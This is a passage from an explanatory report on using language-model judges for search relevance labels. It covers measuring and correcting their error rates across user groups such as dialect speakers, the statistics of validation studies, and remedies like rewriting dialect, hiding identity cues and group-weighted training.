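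The system ranking changed from one profile to another, and in some cases so did the best system. The average tau between two user groups was 0.71 for the 2021 queries and 0.69 for the 2022 queries. Between two invented people, it was 0.74 and 0.77. A tau of 0.69 means that about 15% of system pairs changed order, but nearly all of these pairs were too close to separate with so few queries. No pair had one system significantly better for one profile and the other significantly better for another profile.

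The changes in quality were clearer. With the 2022 queries, average nDCG was significantly lower for children, non-native speakers and novices than for the original queries, and significantly higher for native speakers, experts and older people. Children had the worst results of the eight groups, probably because their profile included an instruction for GPT-4 to make spelling mistakes. In 2021 the original queries usually had the best results, perhaps because the organisers had added passages that Bing had found for those queries. The 15 systems tended to do poorly on the same profiles, so choosing a different system would not have removed most of the inequality.

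All the profiles shared one standard of relevance. A page that satisfied an expert also counted as a good result for a novice, even if the novice couldn't follow it. Alaofi and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest collecting labels that suit each profile.

### The danger of simulated users

A model that misinterprets a group's queries may also write unrealistic ones for that group. In this experiment, GPT-4 wrote the queries and a related model, GPT-4o, labelled the results. If neither model could interpret an expression that dialect speakers use, GPT-4 wouldn't include it in a query, so GPT-4o would never be tested on it. The test could then make the judge look fairer than it is.

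The simulation could also exaggerate a group's difficulties. Alaofi and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Hungarian speakers preferred short, simple keywords when searching in English. In their own 2022 results, keyword queries in the style of mobile users did significantly better than the originals. Real non-native speakers might therefore do better than the simulated ones, although trouble with specialised terms could still make their searches worse. The human check couldn't settle this because all the workers were native English speakers, who could only judge whether a query matched their own idea of how non-native speakers write.

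*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones in another setting, online customer service. GPT-4o acted as the service agent, handling requests such as returning an order. The researchers measured how often the agent succeeded when GPT-4o also played the customer. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then attempted the same tasks.

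The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American English. The difference remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A developer who relied on the simulation would have estimated the average success rate correctly for the first group but about 11 points too high for the second.

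Seshadri and colleagues also measured the error at each level of difficulty:

calibration error = sum over levels of share of tasks at that level × |success with real users − success with simulated users|

The error was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. Some of it probably arose because five simulated runs per task were too few to set the levels precisely. That would have affected both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

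The experiment shows that a generic simulated user represented some people better than others. It does not show how well GPT-4o would imitate a particular dialect, because the simulated customers had no instructions to imitate any group. Simulated queries are still a cheap way to find possible weaknesses, such as poor results for misspelled words, but measuring how much such weaknesses affect a group requires queries from its real members.

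### Judges with different roles

Changing the judge's instructions is another way to see how much a ranking depends on the judge. In their August 2026 study, Mohtadi and Mackenzie and two colleagues gave six models five roles:

- someone whose background suited the query
- an expert in its subject
- someone with an unrelated background
- a checker of facts and sources
- a professional search-quality rater

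For a query about whether teachers should tell parents about state testing, one of the unrelated judges was a designer of nightclub interiors.

These roles described tasks and kinds of expertise, not demographic groups. When the researchers drew on a large set of invented American profiles, they used only the professional skills, not the demographic or cultural details. The study therefore doesn't test the demographic profiles that had proved unreliable for rating offensiveness.

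The first three roles used descriptions from two sources, making eight versions in all. The table shows how these versions affected the ranking of the 59 systems in the 2020 Deep Learning track. The last two columns compare each system's rank with its rank under UMBRELA's usual prompt.

| Judge | Tau with human ranking, no role | Tau with a role | Average places moved | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
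| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.94 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.86 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.93 | 0.93–0.95 | 1.10 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.87–0.95 | 1.56 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.81–0.93 | 2.15 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.63–0.85 | 5.19 | 32 |

The larger models mostly kept the ranking, while Llama 3.1 8B changed it substantially with every role. Model size was less closely linked to the amount of change on the longer queries of TREC 2024, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama moved systems slightly further on average than the small Qwen model. The top of the ranking was also less stable than tau alone indicates. On the TREC 2024 queries, GPT-4o's tau stayed between 0.86 and 0.94 across the roles, while its RBO (with *p* set to 0.9) ranged from 0.60 to 0.99.

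On the 2020 track, only seven of the 472 combinations of a system and a role moved the system in the same direction in the ranking with all six judge models. One ranker based on the language model RoBERTa rose four or five places on average whenever the judge had an unrelated background.

A stable ranking isn't necessarily correct for every group. The ranking may have stayed the same with the larger models because the roles hardly changed their labels. A judge that missed dialect documents in every role would put system X ahead of system Y every time. The experiment was also unlikely to reveal such a problem, because the judges labeled condensed versions of the documents. To save money, the researchers had GPT-4o shorten each document to about 80 tokens, which could have removed any dialect.

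## How to run a validation study before using a judge

A company can avoid choosing the wrong search system if it compares the judge with in-group assessors before it relies on the judge's labels. A validation study has six steps:

1. Name the decision that the labels will support and the groups it affects.
2. Sample queries and documents separately for each group.
3. Recruit in-group assessors and measure how well they agree with one another.
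4. Run the judge on the same documents.
5. Report errors, scale shifts and system rankings for each group.
6. Decide whether to use the judge by a stopping rule fixed in advance.

### The decision, the groups and the tolerance

The decision determines how large an error the company can tolerate. In the example with systems X and Y, an error of just over 0.12 in Y's score on minority queries changed the winner. A study too small to detect an error of that size would not help the company choose between them.

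The company should write down the groups, the measures and the tolerance before it sees any labels, so that it can't later pick the comparison in which the judge looks best. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* includes a checklist for such studies. It covers whether the researchers validated the judge in every language they used it for, gave confidence estimates for each language and tried more than one judge. It also covers how they chose the human assessors, how well those people knew the language and the subject, and whether those people had conflicts of interest. The same checks apply to dialects and other user groups.

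### Sampling by group

If a tenth of users speak a minority dialect, a random sample of 1,000 queries will contain only about 100 of theirs. The company should instead sample the same number of queries from each group, then weight the groups by their real sizes when it needs an overall figure. The documents to be judged should come from the results of every system being compared, because the judge may make different errors on each system's results.

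Relevant documents are often scarce, so it is efficient to sample the documents the judge accepted at a higher rate than those it rejected. The analysis then has to correct for the unequal rates. Suppose the judge accepts 200 of a group's 1,000 documents and rejects 800. Assessors label 100 from each set and find 80 relevant documents among the accepted ones and 5 among the rejected ones. Using only the labeled documents, sensitivity appears to be 80/85, or 94%. But scaling up to the full sets gives about 160 relevant documents among the accepted ones and 40 among the rejected ones, so the judge's sensitivity is about 160/200, or 80%.

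Another way to use fewer human labels is to have people label the documents the judge is least sure about. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly picks the document with the smallest gap between the probabilities of its two most likely grades. After each human label, the method updates a model that corrects the judge's probabilities. At the end, this model labels the documents that people didn't read. On four TREC collections, the method reproduced the original system rankings better than the alternatives did for almost every number of human labels tested.

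The method helps build a test collection cheaply, but its human labels can't validate the judge because they come from the hardest cases. The method would also miss documents that the judge mislabels with high confidence, which may include dialect documents. A validation study needs a random sample from each group, or a sample with known sampling rates, as in the example above.

### How many labels each group needs

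Suppose the judge agrees with assessors on a share *p*₁ of one group's items and *p*₂ of another's. The usual standard for a study is a 5% risk of a false alarm when the groups don't differ and an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real difference. For independent items, this requires approximately

items per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. Distinguishing 80% agreement from 75% takes about 1,100 items per group, while distinguishing 85% from 75% takes about 250.

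The same numbers apply to sensitivity, but count only relevant documents. If a fifth of a group's documents are relevant, assessors have to read about 5,500 to find 1,100. At 25 cents a label, the price of human labels in the 2023 pilot by Faggioli and colleagues, three labels per document would cost about $4,100 for each group. Speakers of a rare dialect may well charge more.

Documents for the same query are not independent, because a judge that misunderstands the query may get all of them wrong. The required number of items must therefore be multiplied by

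1 + (items per query − 1) × correlation between errors on the same query

With ten items per query and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the study needs about 2,100 items instead of 1,100. Labelling fewer documents per query across more queries is usually a better use of the budget.

Matched pairs need fewer items because both versions have the same content. A document that is hard to judge is hard in both versions, so its difficulty cancels out, and only pairs in which the judge is right about one version and wrong about the other affect the comparison:

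pairs = 7.85 × share of pairs with one right and one wrong label / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the judge is right only about the standard version in 7% of pairs and only about the dialect version in 2%, the difference is again 5 points, but about 280 pairs are enough. Assessors also need to label each pair only once, provided speakers have confirmed that the two versions mean the same thing. But the pairs can't replace the larger sample, because they measure the effect of dialect on fixed content and would miss errors on subjects that only one group writes about.

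### Assessors and their disagreements

At least three in-group assessors should label the same part of the sample without seeing the judge's labels or one another's. They should be told what the searcher is looking for, because otherwise their disagreements may reflect different interpretations of the query.

Assessors' mistakes make the judge look worse than it is. Suppose 40% of documents are relevant and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If one assessor per document gives the wrong label 10% of the time, independently of the judge, the judge's measured sensitivity falls to 70%. With a majority vote of three such assessors, it is 77%. If one group's assessors had less training, the judge could therefore appear biased against that group when the real difference is in the accuracy of the human labels.

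Low agreement can also mean that the group's members want different things. The assessors should discuss a sample of their disagreements and correct plain mistakes. Where they still disagree for good reasons, the study should compare the judge's labels with the full distribution of theirs, because a majority vote would hide the minority's view.

### Reporting errors, shifts and rankings

The company should test the judge with the model version, prompt and settings it intends to use, and repeat the runs if the judge's answers vary between them. It should check each new model version too, but it can reuse the human labels.

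Kappa is a poor summary for comparing groups because, for the same error rates, it falls as relevant documents become rarer. Mohtadi and Demartini use Gwet's AC1 instead, which estimates chance agreement differently. If *q* is the average of the shares that the judge and the assessors call relevant, then

AC1 = [observed agreement − 2*q*(1 − *q*)] / [1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*)]

AC1 does not fall sharply as kappa does when relevant documents are rare, but it still depends on their share. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, AC1 rises from 0.70 to 0.87 when the share of relevant documents drops from 50% to 5%. Someone comparing two groups by AC1 could therefore conclude that the judge was better for the group with fewer relevant documents, even though its error rates were the same for both. Sensitivity and specificity, each reported with a confidence interval, allow a direct comparison. Youden's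 J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) does too, and equals 0.70 in both cases.

For graded labels, the report should also give the average difference between the judge's grade and the assessors' grade in each group. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, about 250 independent documents per group are enough to detect a scale shift of 0.2 grades.

To check the system ranking, researchers score every system on each group's queries, once with the human labels and once with the judge's. They then draw a new set of queries at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculate both rankings. After a thousand repetitions, they can report how often the same system ranked first under both sets of labels. With few queries, the top system may change from one draw to the next even under the human labels, and the report should say so.

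### Correcting for known error rates

If a study has measured a judge's error rates, it can correct the judge's totals without changing any individual label. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists published in 1978 for screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

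Suppose 40% of the documents are relevant in each of two groups, A and B. The judge's specificity is 0.9 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.9 for group A and 0.7 for group B.

| Share of documents that are relevant | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 40% | 40% |
| Judge's report | 42% | 34% |
| Corrected with each group's own sensitivity | 40% | 40% |
| Corrected with a pooled sensitivity of 0.88 | 41% | 31% |

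If nine-tenths of the relevant documents in a study came from group A, the pooled sensitivity would be 0.88. Correcting with this figure widens the gap between the groups from 8 points to 10, so a correction based mainly on the majority can be worse for the minority than no correction. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring separate error rates for different kinds of item, such as short and long answers, and the same approach works for groups of users.

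The formula extends to graded labels, but it then requires the probability that the judge gives each grade for each true grade. On a four-grade scale, that means 12 separate rates instead of two, and a small group may not have enough labels to estimate them. Lee and colleagues advise merging rarely used grades.

Correction also adds uncertainty because the error rates are estimates. The formula divides by J, so when J is small, a small mistake in those rates produces a large one in the result.

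### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. People label a random sample, and the judge labels both that sample and a much larger set:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the large set − judge's rate in the sample)

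If the judge accepts a larger share of documents in the large set than in the sample, the sample probably had too few relevant documents, so the method raises the estimate. The size of this correction is multiplied by a weight, λ. The original method sets λ to 1, while a later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that gives the narrowest confidence interval. If the judge is useless, λ is close to 0 and the human estimate stays almost unchanged.

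The next table gives the expected 95% margin of error for groups A and B, in percentage points, if people label 200 random documents per group and the judge labels another 1,000.

| Method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| Error-rate correction | ±6.5 | ±9.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.3 | ±6.5 |
| PPI++ | ±4.7 | ±5.6 |

For group B, the company would do better to ignore the judge than to correct for its errors. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the correction gave less precise results than human labels alone for all seven judges they tested, though for one judge it gave more precise results on an easier benchmark. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85% before the correction can beat human labels alone, even with unlimited labels from the judge.

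The advantage of the correction is that it still works when the share of relevant documents changes. Suppose group B's human sample came from an older collection in which 60% of documents were relevant. The judge would accept 46% of that sample and 34% of the current documents. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would subtract this 12-point difference from 60% and estimate 48% instead of 40%. The error-rate formula would still give 40% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, but they might have changed if, for example, the newer documents were longer or contained more dialect.

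### Error rates can differ between systems

A judge's error rates can also depend on which system it is judging. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when researchers measure these rates on one system and reuse them for another. The judge, Mistral Large, marked answers to exam-style questions from two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, as right or wrong. On biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's.

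| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate human labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates ranked the wrong model first with high confidence, and by a wider margin than the raw labels did. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the right model first but overstated its lead. The judge was almost useless on Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

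Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between systems, both with confidence intervals. A clear difference means that shared error rates are unsafe to use, but finding no clear difference is only weak evidence that they are safe. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the correction using shared error rates still scored Gemma significantly lower.

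In the checklist for publications, Fiedler also asks authors to state whether they corrected the results, how many human labels they used, which sources of random variation the intervals cover, and whether they estimated one system's quality or compared several. The last item is to weaken the conclusion when the diagnostics look bad, instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable answer. A company comparing two search systems for two groups would need four sets of error rates, one for each system and group, because a judge that underrates text in dialect will make more errors on the system that returns more of it.

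### Can the judge replace an assessor?

Calculating a judge's error rate means assuming the human labels are correct. The alternative annotator test (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*) instead measures whether the judge represents a group of people as well as a member of that group does. It requires at least three assessors who label the same 50 to 100 items.

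The test sets aside one assessor at a time. On each item it checks whether the judge or the absent assessor agrees better with the others, and a tie counts for both. The judge beats that assessor if

share of items where the judge does at least as well > share where the assessor does at least as well − ε

and the difference is statistically significant. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the assessors are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the assessors.

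Suppose one speaker of a dialect and the judge each label 100 documents. The speaker's label matches the other speakers' labels better on 15 documents, the judge's matches better on 12, and they tie on 73. The judge therefore does at least as well as the speaker on 85% of the documents, and the reverse is true on 88%. With ε at 0.2, the judge beats this speaker (*t* = −3.26, where values below about −1.66 are significant), but with ε at 0.1 it doesn't (*t* = −1.34). Because the result depends on ε, the company should choose its value before collecting labels.

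A judge can also pass by giving everything the most common label. In a set of ratings of summaries, people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time, and Calderon and colleagues note that a judge that always gave that score would pass. In search, if a group has very few relevant documents, a judge that rejected every document could pass the test for that group. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels.

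*AltRA-Test* does not require the same people to label every item, which helps when each member of a small group has little time. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement among the three changes. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if disagreement increases by no more than 10% in at least 95% of resamples. For example, if agreement between people is 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by up to 0.04. In simulations with 100 items, judges that were better than the human annotators passed 88% of the time, and worse ones passed less than 5% of the time.

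Real judges passed much less often. When 18 models were given a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. None of the 20 datasets concerned search relevance, so a company can't infer from these results that its own judge would pass.

A validation study should run both tests separately for each group. When *AltRA-Test* simulated a larger and a smaller group with different views, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed on the pooled labels. Passing in each group still doesn't prove that the judge treats the groups equally, because the permitted drop in agreement is larger when humans agree less. If agreement is 0.60 in one group and 0.30 in another, the judge may lower it by 0.04 in the first and 0.07 in the second. When agreement is below about 0.1, even random labels can pass, so the test is worth running only when agreement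 is at least 0.2.

### Small groups and multiple tests

Samples shrink quickly when groups are defined by more than one trait. A study with 1,100 relevant documents from speakers of a dialect may have only 30 from older women who speak it. If the judge accepts 80% of those 30, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

A statistical model can improve such estimates by drawing them towards the average of related groups:

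estimate = *w* × the group's own rate + (1 − *w*) × average rate

*w* = variance between groups / (variance between groups + sampling variance)

Suppose sensitivity averages 80% and varies between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the judge accepts only 60% of one group's 30 relevant documents, the weight on that group's own result, *w*, is about 0.32, and the estimate of its sensitivity is 74%. This estimate is more accurate on average, but it can hide a real problem in an unusual group. The report should also show the raw 60% and its interval, and the company should collect more labels from that group before relying on the judge.

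Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% even if the judge treats every group alike. The simplest remedy is to divide 5% by the number of tests, but at 0.5% the sample needed to tell a rate of 80% from one of 75% grows from about 1,100 to 1,850 per group. Calderon and colleagues instead limit the expected share of significant findings that are false, which reduces power less. For a judge tested in five settings with three assessors each, they apply this correction to all 15 comparisons together and report how many settings the judge passed in. It also helps to name a few main comparisons in advance and treat the others as leads for a later study.

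### The stopping rule

A test that finds no significant difference between groups doesn't show that the judge is fair, because a small study will rarely find one. The rule should require the whole confidence interval to lie within the tolerance. If the company tolerates a sensitivity gap of 5 points, it can use this rule:

- If the interval lies entirely within 5 points of zero, use the judge.
- If it lies entirely beyond 5 points, keep human assessors for that group.
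- Otherwise, collect one more batch of labels, of a size fixed in advance, and keep human assessors if the result is still unclear.

Suppose sensitivity is 80% for one group and 78% for another, each measured on 1,100 independent relevant documents. The gap is 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 5.4, so the company needs the additional batch.

Checking the results twice gives an inadequate judge two chances to pass by luck. Using 97.5% intervals both times keeps the overall risk of a wrong pass at or below 5%. Adding labels until the judge passes would remove that protection. The rule should apply to each group's result, because a judge that fails for a small group could still pass on average.

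### When users' groups are unknown

Search companies often don't know which dialect a user speaks, and may have good reasons not to record race or age. They can still recruit volunteers who state their group and contribute real queries. The volunteers may differ from other users, but the company will know whose needs the study measures.

Guessing users' groups from their writing is less reliable. If only 60% of the people in a supposed dialect group speak the dialect, and nobody in the comparison group does, a true sensitivity gap of 20 points will be measured as 12. With the same error, a company that measured a gap of 4 points might accept the judge even though the true gap was nearly 7.

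Mohtadi and Demartini's method looks for trouble without using groups at all. It uses an embedding model to gather query-document pairs with similar meanings into clusters. The documents for one query can fall into several clusters. The researchers then calculate AC1 between the judge and the human assessors in each cluster and take the range for each query:

variation = highest AC1 in any of the query's clusters − lowest AC1 in any of them

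A query is flagged if at least two of the four judges show a variation of 0.5 or more, an unusually large variation for the collection, or a drop from above 0.8 in one cluster to below 0.2 in another. One flagged query asked for Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation. Assessors accepted passages about Medicare's coverage of breathing machines, but the models applied a narrower technical definition and rejected them. For the query "nonconformity in earth science", the models took the geological term to mean social opposition.

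A company could use such flags to decide where to send human assessors, then check whether the flagged queries matter more to some users than to others. But the method needs human labels to measure disagreement, so it can't replace the assessors. Mohtadi and Demartini suggest that ambiguous or definition-seeking queries could be identified in advance without labels, but they did not test this.

Chance can also produce a flag. Suppose a query's documents fall into five clusters of ten, and the judge is right 80% of the time in each. The best and worst clusters will still differ by about three correct labels on average. If half the labels are relevant, that is a variation of about 0.6, which is above the cut-off. Requiring two judges to show the pattern only partly protects against this, because different models often make the same mistakes.

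The experiment covered 97 queries from two TREC collections and four models that are now old, and neither collection recorded who the users were. The clusters grouped queries by meaning rather than by user, so if dialect speakers' queries cover many subjects, errors on them could be spread over many clusters and go unnoticed. The embedding model may also represent dialect poorly and place those queries in the wrong clusters.

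## Ways to make judges more resilient, and how well they work

If a validation study shows that a judge serves one group badly, a company can change the text the judge receives, adjust the judge, or give some of its work to other models or people. Researchers have tested several of these remedies on dialects, but for question answering, trait ratings and sentiment labels rather than relevance judgments. They have tested others only on features of an answer such as its length, position or style, and a judge that ignores length may still misread a dialect.

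### Rewriting dialect into the standard variety

If a judge makes more mistakes on text written in a dialect, a model can first translate the text into the standard variety. This can reduce the gap in error rates between groups when the wording causes the mistakes. It can't help when the judge understands the words but misunderstands what the group needs.

Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, tried this with questions about privacy policies. They used rules to write the questions in five dialects, including Jamaican and Welsh English. A language model received a short description of the dialect and translated each question into Standard American English. It then answered the translated question in the role of a privacy expert. Finally, it compared the answer with the original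 question and revised it, up to twice, if the two didn't fit. These are the scores on one of the two datasets, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Method | Standard American English | Rural African American English | Largest gap between any two varieties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Plain prompt | 0.394 | 0.344 | 0.093 |
| GPT-4o mini | Prompt with examples | 0.605 | 0.573 | 0.058 |
| GPT-4o mini | Rewriting and checking | 0.601 | 0.588 | 0.025 |
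| Llama 3.1 | Plain prompt | 0.469 | 0.349 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.1 | Prompt with examples | 0.546 | 0.463 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.1 | Rewriting and checking | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.029 |

GPT-4o mini improved by 0.207 on standard questions, which needed no translation, so much of the overall gain must have come from the expert role or the checking. Examples in the prompt raised the standard score just as much but left a gap between standard and dialect questions that was more than twice as large. Rewriting and checking together therefore seem to help with dialect questions in particular.

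The result didn't hold for every combination. When DeepSeek-R1 used rewriting, checking and examples together, its largest gap was 0.073, compared with 0.064 for examples alone. Its score on standard questions fell to 0.533, lower than its scores on the other five varieties.

The dialect questions were also artificial, and undoing a fixed set of rules may be easier for a model than translating what people write. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) found that dialect features generated by rules lowered models' performance less than dialect written by people. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) cites research in which significant gaps remained even when models translated dialect within the prompt.

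Rewriting can also change the meaning. In African American English, "the clinic be open late" means that it usually stays open late. If a model rewrites this as "the clinic is open late", the sentence could refer to tonight only. Checking the rewrite against the original is sensible, but a model that misread the original once may misread it again.

Translating documents creates a further problem, because the label then describes a translation that the searcher will never see. A company could instead have the judge grade both the original and the translation, and ask a speaker of the dialect to review the pairs whose grades differ.

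### Hiding identity cues

A name, gender or race can't affect a judge's verdict if it is left out of its input. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured how strong the effect can be when such details are included. They added a statement such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" to the better answer in each pair, and counted how often a judge that had originally picked that answer no longer picked it.

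| Judge | Changed after a gender statement | Changed after a race statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| o4-mini | 18.9% | 25.5% |
| Skywork reward model (V2, Llama 8B) | 15.2% | 21.1% |
| Tulu 3 reward model (8B) | 33.5% | 55.0% |

Deleting the statement would undo all these changes, because that restores the original answer. But some of the changes may have had little to do with identity. Zhou, Huang and colleagues didn't add a neutral statement such as "I am left-handed", which might also have led a judge to assess the answer less favorably.

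Hiding cues works only when they are irrelevant. The same words in a post about sickle cell disease or hair products could help a reader decide whether the advice applies to them. Similarly, Microsoft found that hiding company names made its smaller judge less accurate when the query mentioned a company.

### Describing the information need

A fuller description of what the searcher wants leaves the judge less to guess. Traditional TREC topics have a title, a description of the need, and a narrative that sets out what counts as relevant. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* had language models write such topics for judges to use. The table gives the kappa between TREC assessors and one judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, on all relevance grades. Robust04, an older news collection, came with complete topics, while the Deep Learning tracks supplied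 only queries.

| What the judge received | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 | Robust04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC's own query or topic | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Topic generated from the query alone | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Topic generated from the query, one relevant document and one irrelevant document | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The improvement came from the examples. A model that saw only the query could write a longer description, but it had no new information about the searcher. On Robust04, human-written topics still worked best.

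Fuller topics also made judges stricter. Four judges together accepted 71% of the 2019 documents when given only a title and 60% when given a complete topic. The assessors accepted 44%.

The experiment didn't report results by user group, but the method could reduce a perspective gap. For "football results", a British assessor could mark a soccer page as relevant and an American football page as irrelevant. A topic based on these two labels would specify which sport the searcher meant, so the judge wouldn't need a demographic profile that might trigger stereotypes. But the assessor's choice of examples could make the topic too narrow. If the relevant page were about the Premier League, the model might write a topic that excluded Scottish results.

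### Telling the judge to be fair

The easiest change to a judge is to instruct it to be fair. Kondapally and colleagues asked models for fair and unbiased ratings of tweets in both dialects. The instruction reduced bias when the models received the two versions side by side. It also reduced bias for several traits when they rated each tweet alone. But the effect depended on the exact wording and varied between runs, so a company would have to test its own instruction with its own judge.

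The wording could also backfire by drawing attention to the dialect. In the German experiments, Bui and colleagues found more bias when the prompt named a writer's dialect than when the models were only given text written in it. An instruction to grade the information and ignore spelling and grammar doesn't name a dialect, so it may be a safer starting point.

### Training on matched pairs

Kondapally and colleagues also tried counterfactual fairness fine-tuning, which trains a model to give both versions of a text the same score. They first recorded how Llama 3.1 8B rated each standard tweet on its own. These ratings then became the correct answers for both the standard tweet and its dialect version:

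target(dialect version) = target(standard version) = model's earlier rating of the standard version

When the model rated tweets one at a time, the average gap shrank for half of the 12 traits. The paper is inconsistent about which ones. For example, its introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but its results section lists them among those that got worse. When the model compared tweets side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The target ratings came from tweets rated alone, which may be why the training didn't carry over to comparisons.

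Even successful training of this kind would only make the judge consistent. If it wrongly gave a standard passage a 0, it would learn to give the dialect version a 0 as well. Labels from in-group assessors can correct both grades.

### Labels from underrepresented groups and how to weight them

Training a judge on relevance labels from the group's own members can address most kinds of bias, because the judge learns what they consider relevant. It is also safer than adding a fixed bonus to the score of every dialect text. The reward models Yang tested already tended to score dialect words higher, and a bonus could widen that difference.

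Adding a few in-group labels to a large training set may have little effect. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a group that supplies 10% of the labels has 10% of the influence. Reweighting changes this:

weighted loss = sum over groups of weight(group) × average loss(group)

With 90,000 examples from standard speakers and 10,000 from dialect speakers, weighting the groups equally makes each dialect example, including any with a wrong label, count nine times as much as a standard one.

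Training for the worst-served group goes further. It looks for the settings of the judge, θ, that make the highest group loss as low as possible:

minimise over θ: maximum over groups of average loss(θ, group)

In practice, training can proceed in small steps, each of which shifts weight towards groups with a high loss:

new weight(group) ∝ old weight(group) × e^(η × loss(group))

The constant η sets how fast the weights change. The next table compares three possible judges for the same two groups, using error rates instead of losses.

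| | Errors for standard speakers | Errors for dialect speakers | Average over all users | Average with equal weights | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 10% | 40% | **13%** | 25% | 40% |
| Judge B | 14% | 32% | 15.8% | **23%** | 32% |
| Judge C | 25% | 28% | 25.3% | 26.5% | **28%** |

Judge A would rank first under ordinary training, B under equal weights, and C under worst-group training. Judge C's error rate is four percentage points lower than B's for dialect speakers but 11 points higher for everyone else. A company has to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile before it chooses the objective.

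Worst-group training can also focus on errors that no judge could avoid. If a group's assessors disagree for good reasons, the loss on their labels stays high, so training keeps giving that group more weight. If a group has very few examples, the judge may memorise them instead of learning the dialect. Neither method can satisfy two groups that want different documents for the same query unless the judge also learns what the searcher needs.

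Adding dialect examples to training can have side effects even without new weights. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) warns that it can lower accuracy on standard English.

### Training against length, position and style

Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained judges to resist 12 kinds of irrelevant cue, mostly matters of style or presentation, such as length, confident wording and attractive formatting. They had GPT-4o write bad answers with these features, then trained reward models to score a good answer above both an ordinary bad answer and the embellished ones:

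loss = −log[e^(*s*(good)/τ) / sum over all the answers of e^(*s*(answer)/τ)]

Here *s* is the judge's score, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest-scoring bad answers. For judges that write out a verdict, the researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The table shows how often an added cue made the judge abandon a correct choice.

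| Judge | Ordinary training | Training against cues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, written verdicts | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reward model | 33.3% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | 31.2% | 9.3% |

These overall figures don't show whether the training helped with gender and race statements, which made up only about a fifth of the reward models' test cases. It may not have helped, because the identity cues appeared in the bad answers during training but in the good ones during the test. A judge could therefore have learned to mark down any answer whose writer mentions being a woman or Black. Putting the cues in good and bad training answers equally often would avoid teaching this.

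Too much of this training made judges worse at their main task. The written-verdict judge agreed with human preferences on 60.7% of one benchmark when its training set had one cue example for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, agreement fell to 53.2% and the judge resisted cues no better.

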